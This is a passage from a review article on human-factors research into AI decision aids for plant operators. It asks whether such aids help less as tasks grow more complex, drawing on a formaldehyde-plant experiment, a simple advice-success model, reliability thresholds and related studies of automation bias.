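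The groups may have differed. Amazu and colleagues say they split participants equally, but they don't mention random assignment, and they collected data at two institutes. Each group had about 22 people, so a few stronger students in Group 2 could shift its success rate by ten points or more. The AI group also got its questions about the plant at different times, which could matter because a question at a bad moment in an alarm flood could cause a participant to lose the reactor.

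Mietkiewicz and colleagues name the participants' lack of real control-room experience as a limitation. Their inexperience affects the comparison between kinds of support as well as the overall success rate. Someone who has just learned what the valves do may benefit more than an experienced operator from being told which one to turn, and may also be worse at noticing when the advice doesn't apply.

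### What can still be said

The evidence on speed is better than the evidence on success. In Mietkiewicz and colleagues' data, participants with the AI switched to manual control an average of 203 seconds sooner than those without it in the medium-complexity scenario. In the reactor scenario, they switched only 73 seconds sooner, which wasn't a significant difference (p = 0.14). The AI's speed advantage does seem to have been smaller there, though switching to manual control couldn't fix the fault in that scenario.

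The AI may also have done some harm. Survival time in the reactor scenario averaged 788 seconds without the AI and 680 seconds with it, out of a possible 1,080, if Mietkiewicz and colleagues measured it as Amazu and colleagues did. The difference narrowly misses significance in both papers (p = 0.08 and p = 0.06), so it is too uncertain to rely on, but it gives no sign that the AI helped people last longer.

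Workload is the only outcome for which the team tested whether the AI's effect changed with complexity. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, used a model with the interaction term that the regression lacks, with data from 41 participants, 21 of whom had the AI. Pupils were smaller with the AI (p = 0.003), which usually indicates less mental effort, and the effect did not clearly depend on the scenario (p = 0.849). In the reactor scenario, pupils averaged 3.31 millimetres with the AI and 3.62 without, about the same gap as at low complexity. The analysis seems to treat several runs by the same person as independent, which makes the first p-value too small, and a brighter screen can also shrink pupils. Still, there is no sign in these data that the AI stopped reducing effort at high complexity.

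So the AI may have kept reducing effort in the reactor scenario without making success more likely. Coloured alarms probably helped operators succeed during the alarm flood, but nobody has shown that adding this AI to them improved success further. It is a reasonable hypothesis that AI support becomes worse than simpler support once a task is complex enough, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

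## Why might advice help less as a task gets harder?

Operators fail more often at hard tasks, so good advice has more failures to prevent. If the AI in the formaldehyde experiment really helped at medium complexity but not at high complexity, something other than difficulty must have cancelled the benefit.

### A simple model of advice

Suppose an operator without an aid succeeds with probability h. The aid's reliability, r, is the probability that its advice is right. The operator accepts right advice with probability a and wrong advice with probability b. An operator who accepts the advice succeeds if it is right and fails if it is wrong. An operator who rejects the advice still succeeds with probability h.

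When the advice is right, the operator succeeds with probability a + (1 − a)h. When it is wrong, they have to reject it and then solve the problem alone, which has probability (1 − b)h. Overall,

success with the aid = r·[a + (1 − a)h] + (1 − r)·(1 − b)h

Subtracting h gives the difference that the aid makes:

change in success = r·a·(1 − h) − (1 − r)·b·h

The first term is the failures that right advice prevents, and the second is the successes that wrong advice spoils.

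In an invented medium task with h = 0.70, r = 0.95, a = 0.80 and b = 0.50, the change is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.30 − 0.05 × 0.50 × 0.70, or about +0.21, so success rises from 70% to 91%. In an invented hard task with h = 0.40, r = 0.50, a = 0.40 and b = 0.60, both terms are 0.12, so the aid makes no difference.

The second task is harder, but the aid is also less reliable and the operator uses it less effectively. In the table, h stays at 0.40 while the other values change one at a time.

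| Invented hard task (h = 0.40) | r | a | b | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same aid and same acceptance as in the medium task | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 | +0.45 |
| Less reliable aid | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | +0.14 |
| Operators accept less right advice | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.50 | +0.22 |
| Operators accept more wrong advice | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.60 | +0.44 |
| All three changes | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

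With the same aid and the same operator habits, the gain on the hard task is more than twice the gain on the medium one, so difficulty alone makes the aid more useful. None of the three changes removes the gain by itself, and accepting more wrong advice has little effect when the aid is rarely wrong. The last row is pessimistic because its operators accept wrong advice more often than right advice. If they accepted half of the right advice and half of the wrong advice, the aid would still add five percentage points.

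### What the model assumes

The biggest assumption is that the aid and the operator make errors independently, so that h is the same whether the advice is right or wrong. In practice, the same misleading readings can lead both to the same error. For example, a person could easily have made the AI's initial mistake in the medium-complexity scenario.

To drop the assumption, let h₀ be the operator's chance of succeeding alone in the events where the aid is wrong. The formula becomes

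change in success = a·(r − h) + (a − b)·(1 − r)·h₀

The first term is what operators gain by replacing their own judgement with the aid's, and the second is what they gain by telling right advice from wrong. If they can't tell, a equals b and the second term disappears. The aid then helps only if it is right more often than the operator, regardless of whether the two make errors on the same cases.

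If operators can tell the difference, shared errors reduce the gain but don't eliminate it. In the row with the less reliable aid, the gain is 14 points when errors are independent. It falls to 8 points if operators always fail where the aid fails, and rises to 20 if they perform as well as possible in those events.

The model also assumes one piece of advice per event, that rejecting advice has no downside, and that correct advice always works once the operator accepts it. The last two assumptions matter a lot for hard tasks.

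Nobody can fit the model to the formaldehyde experiment yet, because Amazu and colleagues give no figures for r, a or b. The button for accepting the AI's advice could have supplied a and b, but the researchers observed that participants often forgot to press it.

### How reliable does an aid have to be?

Setting the change in success to zero in the original formula gives the reliability at which an aid breaks even:

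break-even reliability = b·h / (a·(1 − h) + b·h)

The break-even reliability is 0.59 for the medium task. For the hard task, it is 0.29 if operators accept advice as they did in the medium task, and 0.50 if they accept it as in the last row of the table. When a equals b, the break-even reliability is h. So the harder the task, the less reliable an aid has to be to help, unless operators also get worse at using it.

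Wickens and Dixon proposed a better-known, fixed threshold in 2007, estimating that aids below about 70% reliability can be worse than no aid at all. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes how Wickens and Dixon reached that number and then tests it.

Wickens and Dixon analyzed 35 comparisons between people with an imperfect aid and people without one, which Rein and colleagues count as coming from 16 studies. They scored most comparisons +1 if people performed significantly better with the aid, −1 if they performed significantly worse, and 0 otherwise. A straight line fitted to the scores against the aid's reliability crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.77).

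This scoring discards a lot of information, because a large benefit in a small study can score 0, the same as no benefit. Rein and colleagues used the size of each effect instead, measured as d, the difference between the two conditions divided by the standard deviation. Their 34 comparisons from 12 studies gave

d = 7.11r − 4.64

which crosses zero at 0.65. That is close to 0.70, but the confidence interval runs from 0.39 to 0.72, and reliability accounts for only 24% of the variation in the effects. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) cites later work by Rein and colleagues for performance gains at 67% reliability, which doesn't contradict either estimate by much.

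Only two of the 12 studies found negative effects, and without them there would be no threshold to estimate. Both came from one research group using similar tasks. Aids of similar reliability also had very different effects. In an artificial visual search, an aid with 67% reliability improved performance by about three standard deviations, while in a flight simulation, an aid with 60% reliability that raised many false alarms made performance worse by more than two. In both studies that found harm, people had several tasks to do at once.

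This spread is unsurprising if the break-even point depends on h, a and b. If people accept right and wrong advice equally often, the threshold would be about 70% for tasks they get right 70% of the time alone. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, similarly summarise earlier results as showing that aids improve performance when they are more reliable than the person alone. They add that people may keep depending on an aid after its reliability drops below about 75%, even when they would do better to ignore it.

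Another reason not to apply the 70% figure to control rooms is that these studies mostly used yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a threat is present, where a coin toss can be right half the time. An operator diagnosing a plant has to choose among many possible faults, so an aid that names the right one half the time could be very useful.

### Reliability can fall in unfamiliar events

An aid can be reliable on average but perform poorly in the events where operators most want help. If an aid is right in 98% of 90 familiar events and in half of 10 unfamiliar ones, its average accuracy is still 93%.

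The average also depends on which correct results are counted. Rein and colleagues examined software that warns air traffic controllers up to 20 minutes before two aircraft may come too close. Its reliability was above 65% when they counted every pair of aircraft it correctly ignored, and below 65% when they didn't. An aid for plant operators that stays silent through months of normal operation could get an excellent score in the same way.

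The formaldehyde aid shows why unfamiliar events are a problem for this kind of AI. It explains odd readings by testing faults that its designers put in the diagram, so it can't identify one they left out. Mietkiewicz and colleagues describe several other compromises. Splitting the readings into finer ranges makes the advice more precise, but the probability tables soon become too large to compute in time. A general model of the whole plant could replace detailed models of its parts, but its recommendations would probably be more generic. Where no physical equation was available, the designers filled in the tables from prior probabilities or logical rules, which they want to revise to match real conditions better. These limitations probably matter most for faults that spread across several sections of a plant.

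It is hard to say how reliable the aid was in the reactor scenario. Its first recommendation didn't fix the problem, but it was correct in the sense that the experiment's designers wanted participants to try it.

### Operators may ignore right advice

People often make poor use of good aids. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants made yes-or-no judgements with an aid that would be right about 93% of the time if it leaned towards neither answer. The aid also gave its level of certainty. Participants still combined its judgements with their own almost as inefficiently as the least efficient models the researchers considered, and much less efficiently than pairs of people combine theirs.

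People's willingness to accept advice also changes with experience. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) pooled earlier experiments on aids that raise alarms. When a larger share of alarms was valid, people more often acted on an alarm without checking it (a regression coefficient of 0.74). The same was true of trusting the aid when it was silent (0.89). People checked more often when the aid was less reliable.

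A less reliable aid can help less both because less of its advice is right and because people accept less of it. Suppose operators can't tell right advice from wrong and accept advice exactly as often as it is right, so a and b both equal r. The change in success is then r·(r − h). If operators succeed 40% of the time without advice (h = 0.40), the gain falls from 52 points at 95% reliability to 5 points at 50%, so roughly halving the reliability removes about nine-tenths of the benefit. Accepting advice at this rate also limits the harm from a very unreliable aid, because operators would accept little of its advice.

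Amazu and colleagues found several reasons why participants in the formaldehyde experiment didn't use correct advice. Some didn't notice the AI's suggestions straight away, many preferred the on-screen procedures, and others turned to the AI only when they realised they didn't have time to follow the procedures thoroughly. Mietkiewicz and colleagues recommend the aid for when time is short, and suggest that operators otherwise use the ordinary procedures, because working through them builds understanding.

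These observations don't explain why the AI would stop helping in the reactor scenario in particular. The AI group's speed in the tank scenarios suggests that enough people noticed and used the advice there. Ignored advice can explain the difference only if participants ignored more of it in the reactor scenario, and Amazu and colleagues don't report whether they did.

### Checking advice takes time

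An operator who reads a recommendation, checks it against the state of the plant and then rejects it has less time left to solve the problem. In the model, their chance of success after rejecting advice is then lower than h. In the last row of the table, operators reject half of all advice. If the lost time lowers their chance of success after a rejection from 0.40 to 0.30, an aid that had no net effect now reduces overall success by five percentage points.

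An experiment by Wickens and Colcombe shows that more detailed advice can slow people down when a task gets harder. Twelve student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor on target while watching a small traffic display for aircraft on a collision course. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and an aid that was 75% reliable warned of conflicts. In some sessions the aid gave a plain warning, and in others it had an extra level for "maybe". The extra level helped pilots respond faster when the cursor was stable, but it slowed them down when the cursor was unstable and left them less attention to spare.

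Twelve students is a small sample, and the difficulty came from the joystick task rather than the task the aid supported. Plant operators also usually have minutes to decide, not seconds. But an alarm flood creates much the same problem, because each alarm takes attention away from checking the advice.

Accepting advice without checking it can be a sensible choice. Participants in Schuler's experiments looked for threats in images while also doing a tracking task. They gave up some accuracy on the threats to pay more attention to tracking. An operator who accepts advice without checking it in an emergency saves time but loses the chance to catch wrong advice.

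The procedures in the formaldehyde experiment also made it slow to check the AI's advice. Some included an instruction to wait but didn't specify how long, which tempted participants to act at once. Some referred participants to a second procedure, which meant more searching. Participants who compared the advice with the procedures had to deal with these problems as well as the fault.

### Advice can compete with other guidance

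By the end of the reactor scenario, a participant in the AI group could have had overlapping guidance from the alarm colours, the on-screen procedures, the AI and the supervisor. Some participants who tried to follow the AI and the procedures at the same time became confused and thought the two disagreed. Amazu and colleagues report that this hurt their performance and their trust in the AI, and that they then stopped using it.

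Amazu and colleagues describe these conflicts as a misunderstanding. A likely cause is that the AI gave a shortened version of the procedure. An operator who reads both the AI's list and the full procedure can't easily tell whether the AI left out a step because it was unnecessary or because the AI had diagnosed a different fault. Comparing the two is tedious even in normal conditions and much harder with alarms going off.

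Participants also failed to follow good advice from a human supervisor during the alarm flood, so the problem was not limited to the AI. The supervisor told them to concentrate on the reactor alarm and ignore the rest, but none of them attended only to that alarm. Amazu and colleagues suggest that the number of alarms overwhelmed them. Some participants never called the supervisor, even though communication was key to success in this scenario.

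### Operators may lose track of the plant

The AI group scored lower on the live questions, significantly so on monitoring and intervention but not on planning. Mietkiewicz and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which the AI improved performance but reduced situation awareness. They suggest that people relied too much on the AI, while those who worked through the procedures took longer but understood the situation better.

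Operators who follow advice may lose track of the plant. This is close to Bainbridge's argument that people who follow advice don't build up their own picture of the process. If so, it would hurt most in hard tasks, because an operator who has lost track of the plant is worse at spotting wrong advice and less likely to succeed after rejecting it.

However, the two groups didn't answer the same questions. Participants without the AI had to say which alarm they should verify first and why, while those with the AI had to say what its suggestion was about and whether that suggestion was clear. This and the difference in timing could explain some of the gap in scores. The trade-off is plausible, but the gap is weak evidence for it.

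The evidence on workload is a little better. The AI group's pupils were smaller in the reactor scenario too, which suggests less mental effort. Mietkiewicz and colleagues also found that the AI group's average pulse was seven to nine beats per minute lower in every scenario, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.148). Skin conductance, a sign of arousal, was lower with the AI in the tank scenarios and higher in the reactor scenario, but these differences were not significant either.

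The smaller pupils suggest less mental effort, so extra effort is a poor explanation for the missing benefit in the reactor scenario. But operators may have put in less effort either because the AI relieved them of unnecessary work or because they stopped checking the plant, and the measurements can't distinguish between the two.

### The remedy may be out of reach

The model so far assumes that right advice always works. Suppose instead that an operator who accepts it succeeds with probability s. Then

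change in success = r·a·(s − h) − (1 − r)·b·h

With the medium task's aid and acceptance, the gain on the hard task was 45 points. That gain falls to about 7 points if s is 0.50 and disappears if s is 0.40. The aid is still right 95% of the time and operators still accept most of its right advice, but following it barely improves their chances of success. No single change in the table had such a large effect.

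The reactor scenario fits this description well, because a participant who learned the cause early still had to wait for the field operator. In the tank scenarios, the AI could identify the fault and recommend a few settings that would solve the problem. In the reactor scenario, it could recommend a cooling temperature, but the participant still had to manage the reactor as more alarms came in.

Correct advice can also fail because people carry it out badly. Amazu and colleagues observed that some participants with the AI accidentally skipped crucial steps and failed to solve the problem. Participants were often unsure whether their actions were working, so they gave up on the recommended steps and tried other procedures, some of which were wrong. Switching procedures is probably more tempting in the reactor scenario. The pressure recovers after the right action in a tank scenario, but in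 the reactor scenario the original fault remains, and the best result is that the reactor doesn't overheat.

The most plausible explanation for why the AI would help in the tank scenarios but not in the reactor scenario is that participants couldn't fix the reactor problem from the control room. This limit applied only to the reactor scenario, and it could have made the advice less useful even if the AI was reliable and participants trusted it. Other features of the scenario may have contributed too. If this limit was the main problem, AI advice could still be very useful in an equally complex emergency that operators can fix from the control room.

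## Do other experiments find more benefit or less on hard tasks?

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether AI helps more on hard tasks. People matching faces gained more from an aid when they had less time to look, but manufacturing managers who used an AI chatbot lost their advantage on their hardest task. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether the aid gets worse as the task gets harder, which researchers often don't measure.

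### How much AI helps on average

The broadest evidence comes from a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the numbers. By October 2026 they had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers.

The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, speed and quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to the same scale, Hedges' g. This is the d from the previous section with a slight correction for small samples. For example, if people alone average 70 points with a standard deviation of 15, a g of 0.53 means that people with AI average about 78. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it.

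On average, AI improved people's performance, with a g of 0.53 for augmentation (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). But people using AI did worse on average than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The average g for this comparison, called synergy, was −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). It is based on only 171 results, because most experiments never tested the AI alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), an earlier meta-analysis by the same team, found the same pattern. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI, and got 0.64 for augmentation and −0.23 for synergy. The two meta-analyses share almost no experiments. The lower augmentation figure in 2026 doesn't show that AI has become less helpful, because the confidence intervals overlap and the selection rules differ. For example, the 2024 meta-analysis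 included only experiments that also tested the AI alone.

These averages are a poor guide to any one control room. In the 2026 data, about 93% of the variation between results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. Smaller experiments also reported larger augmentation, which may mean the average is too high. Vaccaro and colleagues included only generative AI, such as language models, and excluded rule-based aids and simple predictive models. The 2026 results therefore don't cover many of the aids in real plants, and probably don't cover the formaldehyde aid either. The 2024 results cover technology closer to these aids, but few of the tasks resembled running a plant.

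### Hard for whom?

The strongest predictor of augmentation in the 2026 meta-analysis was whether the AI alone beat the human alone (p = 0.007). People gained a lot from AI that was better at the task than they were, but not from AI that was worse. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found an average augmentation of 0.74 when the AI was better.

In one experiment, participants had to spot fake hotel reviews and, in a separate task, classify pictures of birds. The AI was right 73% of the time on both. People alone were right 55% of the time on the reviews and 81% on the birds, so the reviews were much harder for them. With the AI, they reached 69% on the reviews and 90% on the birds, a gain of 14 percentage points on the hard task and 9 on the easier one.

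The results for synergy were the opposite. On the reviews, people with the AI did worse than the AI alone, but on the birds they did better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgement.

So how hard a task is for people doesn't predict how much AI will help them. People have more to gain when a task is hard for them but not for the AI, because the AI's lead over them grows. If the task is hard for both, that lead may shrink or disappear. This fits the gain formula in the previous section, where advice that people can't evaluate helps only if the AI is right more often than they are.

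The meta-analyses can't confirm this explanation, because experiments with strong AI may differ from the others in many ways. Vaccaro and colleagues call their 2026 analysis of predictors exploratory, and they didn't correct for multiple comparisons. Better evidence comes from experiments that make one task harder and measure how the benefit changes.

### Harder tasks with an equally reliable aid

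The cleanest of these experiments used time pressure. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for 10, 5 or 2 seconds and asked whether both photos showed the same person. Participants answered alone, saw a simulated face recognition system's answer, and then gave a final answer. The system was right in 92.3% of cases at every time limit, and the researchers told participants so.

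| Viewing time | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the aid | Gain (percentage points) | Share of the gap to the aid that people closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 12.2 | 49% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 13.8 | 51% |
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 14.8 | 50% |

(The accuracy alone follows from the averages that Hua and colleagues report.)

The gain was significantly larger at 2 seconds than at 10. The last column shows that participants closed about half of the gap between their own accuracy and the aid's, however long they had looked. This suggests that they gained more under time pressure because their own accuracy was further below the aid's. There is no sign that they used the advice any better.

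They also remained well below the aid's 92.3% throughout, so this is augmentation without synergy. The faces disappeared before the advice came, so participants couldn't check it against the photos, whereas operators can usually check the advice they get. In an earlier version with easier faces, Hua and colleagues saw the same pattern but no significant effect, probably because people were already so accurate alone that the aid couldn't help much.

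Whether an aid protects people from time pressure seems to depend on when they see its advice. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2022) gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to search X-ray images of luggage. Time pressure hurt performance with and without the aid when the advice came before people inspected the image, but hurt only those without the aid when the advice came afterward. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people with the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

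*Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* describes a later experiment by the same researchers, Rieger and Manzey, in which people searched for letters in simulated medical images. Time pressure made people without an aid worse at finding the targets, but it had no such effect on people with a highly reliable aid. Participants searched less of the image under time pressure, and also when they had the aid. People with the aid seem to have kept up their performance by following it without checking it thoroughly, which works as long as the aid is right.

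Other studies of time pressure are less encouraging. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, people were slightly less accurate with an aid (86.3%) than without one (88.3%), averaged over high and low time pressure. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject an aid's advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. With less time, they were worse at telling which advice to accept. Showing them more about the aid's reasoning helped in general but didn't prevent this decline. An aid can still be more useful under time pressure if people's performance without it falls further than their performance with it.

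Besides time pressure, a task can be hard because what people are judging is unclear, as in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). University students decided whether each of four shapes was closer to a circle or an ellipse. Two shapes were easy to classify and two were difficult. One aid was right 82% of the time and another 50%, which is no better than chance. These figures cover easy and difficult shapes together, and apparently neither aid was designed to be less accurate on the difficult ones.

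In the first experiment, each student did 400 trials with each aid and 400 alone, in separate sessions. The better aid raised accuracy on difficult shapes by only about one percentage point, with a confidence interval that includes zero. On easy shapes, accuracy was slightly lower with the aid. The second experiment mixed trials with each aid and unaided trials at random, and gave a clearer result. The better aid made students more accurate on difficult shapes (by 0.63 standard deviations) but not significantly so on easy ones. The coin-toss aid didn't significantly improve accuracy on either.

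Zhang and colleagues also measured processing efficiency, to see whether students gained accuracy simply by taking longer. They used a ratio called the capacity coefficient:

C(t) = ln F₁(t) / ln F₂(t)

F₁(t) is the share of trials people have answered by time t without the aid, and F₂(t) is the share with it. Suppose that after 0.6 seconds, people have answered 50% of trials without the aid and 60% with it. Then C is ln 0.5 / ln 0.6, or about 1.36. A value of 1 means the aid makes no difference, and a higher value means it makes people more efficient.

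When the advice was right, C was not clearly different from 1 in either experiment, so the aid didn't make people more efficient. In the second experiment, students became more accurate on difficult shapes with the better aid, but they took slightly longer to answer than without any aid.

This supports the idea that a reliable aid helps more on difficult items, though the evidence is modest. In the first experiment, Zhang and colleagues excluded four students who were wrong more than half the time when the better aid gave wrong advice on difficult shapes. They took these errors to mean that the students weren't engaged, but the students could equally have been relying too much on the aid, in which case excluding them would hide the over-reliance. The judgements also took less than 1.5 seconds, which is very different from diagnosing a plant.

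### Easy tasks where using AI isn't worth the time

An aid can also help less on easy tasks because people have to spend time using it. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The efficiency-gain illusion* with 12 kinds of everyday task, each in an easy and a hard version. For example, the easy versions included adding two numbers and naming one Olympic medallist, while the hard versions required adding seven numbers and naming five medallists.

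One experiment randomly assigned about 1,000 people to work alone or with a chatbot. On the easy versions of the tasks, people averaged 60 seconds alone and 70 seconds with the chatbot. Over all 24 tasks, the chatbot saved an average of 7.5 seconds, which implies a saving of more than 20 seconds on the hard versions. People were significantly faster with the chatbot on six tasks, five of which were hard versions. They were slower with it on five tasks, including a hard one about mixing six colours of paint.

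The cause was mostly the effort of asking the AI. People spent an average of 49 seconds writing a prompt and 38 seconds waiting for and reading the answer. That time is much the same for any short question, so it outweighs the benefit when the task itself takes only a minute.

People who only read the tasks predicted that AI would save them 56 seconds on average. They were good at predicting how long they would take alone, but expected to need 43 seconds with AI, when people who actually used it needed 86. Trying AI didn't correct the error. People who had just done two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks that followed, compared with 27.7% for people who had worked alone. Researchers therefore shouldn't rely on operators' impressions of whether an aid saves time.

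Yu and colleagues measured time and effort, not success. Before analysing the times, they removed wrong or careless answers, which made up 4.7% of answers from people working alone and 2.3% from people with AI. Even the hard versions of their tasks took less than five minutes, and adding seven numbers is not complex by control-room standards. The time and effort spent asking for help is also specific to chatbots. The formaldehyde aid displayed its advice without a prompt, so operators only had to read it, which may partly explain why it could speed people up even at low complexity.

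### Harder tasks with a less reliable aid

In real operations, the cases that are hard for people are often hard for the aid too. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, built this into a simulation of ships on a collision course. Participants steered one ship and had eight seconds to choose a manoeuvre. An aid called Caskade recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course.

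In the first experiment, 72 psychology students went through 40 encounters, of which 32 required a turn. Caskade gave the wrong direction in four of these, so its turn advice was 87.5% reliable. Students followed it 72% of the time when it was correct and 68% of the time when it was wrong, which suggests that they could barely tell correct advice from wrong. They were more willing to turn right, as the rules of navigation usually require, than left. When students followed correct advice, the ships passed almost twice as far apart as when they didn't follow it. Pharmer and colleagues varied the difficulty of the encounters here but didn't analyse its effect.

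They did so in the second experiment, with 56 students. An encounter was harder if the ships would pass very close to each other without a turn, because it is then hard to see which direction is safer. The researchers also made Caskade wrong more often on these encounters.

| Difficulty | Encounters requiring a turn | Wrong advice | How often students followed the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 0% | 80.6% |
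| Medium | 11 | 27% | 73.4% |
| High | 12 | 41% | 64.3% |

Pharmer and colleagues found that students relied on the aid less on harder problems, the opposite of what they had expected. They suggest that the students noticed the aid's errors, lost trust in it and perhaps had too much confidence in their own judgement.

Students followed advice less often on hard encounters partly because more of it was wrong. Overall, they followed 57% of wrong advice and 75% of right advice. If they had kept to these two rates at every level of difficulty, they would have followed about 75% of the advice on easy encounters and 68% on hard ones, which is about half of the drop that Pharmer and colleagues observed. The rest of the drop suggests that students also became warier of advice in general on hard encounters.

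This wariness was reasonable, because Caskade was right on only 7 of the 12 hard encounters, and guessing between left and right would be right about half the time. Students made a more obvious mistake on the easy encounters, where they rejected about a fifth of the aid's advice even though it was always right. Half of the participants also saw Caskade's confidence in each recommendation, which was lower for harder encounters, but they followed the advice about as often as the others.

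The experiment shows that people may use an aid less on hard problems, but it can't show whether the aid helped them less, since nobody did the task without Caskade. Difficulty and reliability also changed together, so we can't tell which made the students warier.

### A close parallel to the formaldehyde experiment

Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, also compared AI with simpler support at three levels of complexity. They gave 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries a year of simulated factory data. One group explored the data with a dashboard of charts and filters. The other used a chatbot instead, which could look up the same machine signals, alarms and maintenance records. The more complex tasks required participants to use more pieces of information and do more with them.

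| Complexity | Accuracy with the chatbot | Accuracy with the dashboard | Chatbot's lead (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.933 | 0.857 | 0.077 (0.019 to 0.134) |
| Medium | 0.866 | 0.827 | 0.038 (−0.035 to 0.111) |
| High | 0.470 | 0.502 | −0.032 (−0.092 to 0.031) |

Accuracy here is the share of possible points that participants scored. The dashboard's lead on the hardest task could easily be due to chance, but the change in the chatbot's lead between the easiest and hardest tasks was significant (p = 0.029 after correction for multiple comparisons). The formaldehyde experiment lacks this test for success, so the managers' results are better evidence that an AI's advantage can shrink as complexity rises.

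On the easiest task, managers with the dashboard missed 14% of the points, and the chatbot recovered about half of that. On the hardest task, they missed half of the points and the chatbot recovered none, so a lack of room for improvement can't explain why it didn't help there.

The chatbot also reduced workload at every difficulty level, though by less on the two harder tasks. On the hardest task, managers with the chatbot reported less effort but were no more accurate. The pupil measurements in the formaldehyde experiment hint at a similar pattern.

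Figliè and colleagues think a chatbot suits questions with a direct answer, while a complex decision requires people to compare many pieces of information. A dashboard keeps that information in view. With a chatbot, people have to remember earlier answers or scroll back to them, and they can't easily see what an answer is based on. This explanation is plausible. If it is right, the problem is the chat format rather than AI advice itself. The explanation wouldn't apply directly to the formaldehyde aid, which operators had in addition to their ordinary displays and procedures.

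But the chatbot may have given worse answers on the hardest task. It ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model far weaker than the best models of late 2026, and Figliè and colleagues don't report how accurate it was on its own. Practice might also explain the result. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, with the hardest last, so managers may have got better at using the dashboard as the tasks got harder. The researchers cite earlier work in which the advantage of chatbots over graphical displays faded with repeated use.

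### Does reliability explain the disagreement?

The table below sorts the experiments by what happened to the aid's reliability as the task got harder.

| Experiment | What made the task harder | Aid's reliability on harder tasks | Result on harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues, faces | less time to look | constant (92.3%) | larger gain |
| Rieger and Manzey, medical images | less time | high, apparently constant | aid prevented the loss from time pressure |
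| Zhang and colleagues, shapes, 82% aid | less distinct shapes | apparently constant | larger gain in accuracy |
| Yu and colleagues, everyday tasks | longer versions | not measured, probably high | time saved instead of lost |
| Pharmer and colleagues, ships | closer encounters | fell from 100% to 59% | people followed advice less; gain not measured |
| Figliè and colleagues, factory data | more information to combine | not measured | chatbot's lead disappeared |
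| Formaldehyde experiment | more alarms and steps | not measured; less complete model | speed gains mostly disappeared |

In the experiments where the aid stayed reliable, people gained at least as much from it on harder tasks as on easier ones. The benefit shrank only in experiments where the aid may have become less reliable. This pattern fits the explanation well. Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing it directly, because they varied difficulty and reliability separately. On difficult shapes, the 82% reliable aid helped and the 50% reliable aid didn't, so a large enough drop in reliability does remove the benefit.

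However, the experiments also differ in what "hard" means. In the experiments where the aid's reliability was constant, people made one quick choice between two answers, and accepting the right one completed the task. Less time or a less distinct shape made these tasks harder but not more complex. The managers, and the operators in the formaldehyde experiment, had to combine information or carry out several steps, and nobody measured the aid's reliability at each level of complexity. The benefit could have shrunk in these two experiments because the AI got worse, because people found its answers harder to use, or because good advice wasn't enough to solve the problem.

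Researchers can also mistake the difficulty of a complex task for an effect of complexity on how people handle advice. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, re-analysed data from a trip-planning experiment in which people made a choice, saw an AI's advice and chose again. When the advice was wrong, people seemed to do worse on more complex trips. But they had also been less accurate on these trips before they saw any advice. Once Liu accounted for this, the apparent effect of complexity was much smaller.

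Falling reliability is therefore a good explanation for part of the disagreement, and it should be the first thing to check when an aid stops helping on complex tasks. Checking it for the managers wouldn't take a new experiment, because Figliè and colleagues stored every message between the participants and the chatbot. They could count how often the chatbot's answers were right on each of the three tasks.

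## What happens when the advice is wrong?

If aids are less reliable on hard tasks, a lot depends on whether operators catch the wrong advice.

Over-reliance, which researchers usually call *automation bias*, covers two kinds of error. A person makes a commission error by acting on wrong advice, and an omission error by missing a problem that the aid didn't flag. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of automated advice in hiring, quotes a standard definition by Mosier and colleagues that includes both.

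An operator at the formaldehyde plant could make either a commission error or an omission error. When the nitrogen supply failed, the AI first attributed the problem to the automatic control. An operator who acted on that diagnosis by adjusting the valve and waiting for the pressure to recover would have made a commission error. Watching only the AI's panel, and so missing a fault that its model didn't cover, would be an omission error.

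*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment with software that warns of mistakes in prescriptions. Participants overlooked mistakes that the software missed, and they acted on warnings that were clinically wrong. But they made far fewer errors when the warnings were right, so switching the software off would have been a poor remedy.

### Why wrong advice is harder to catch in complex tasks

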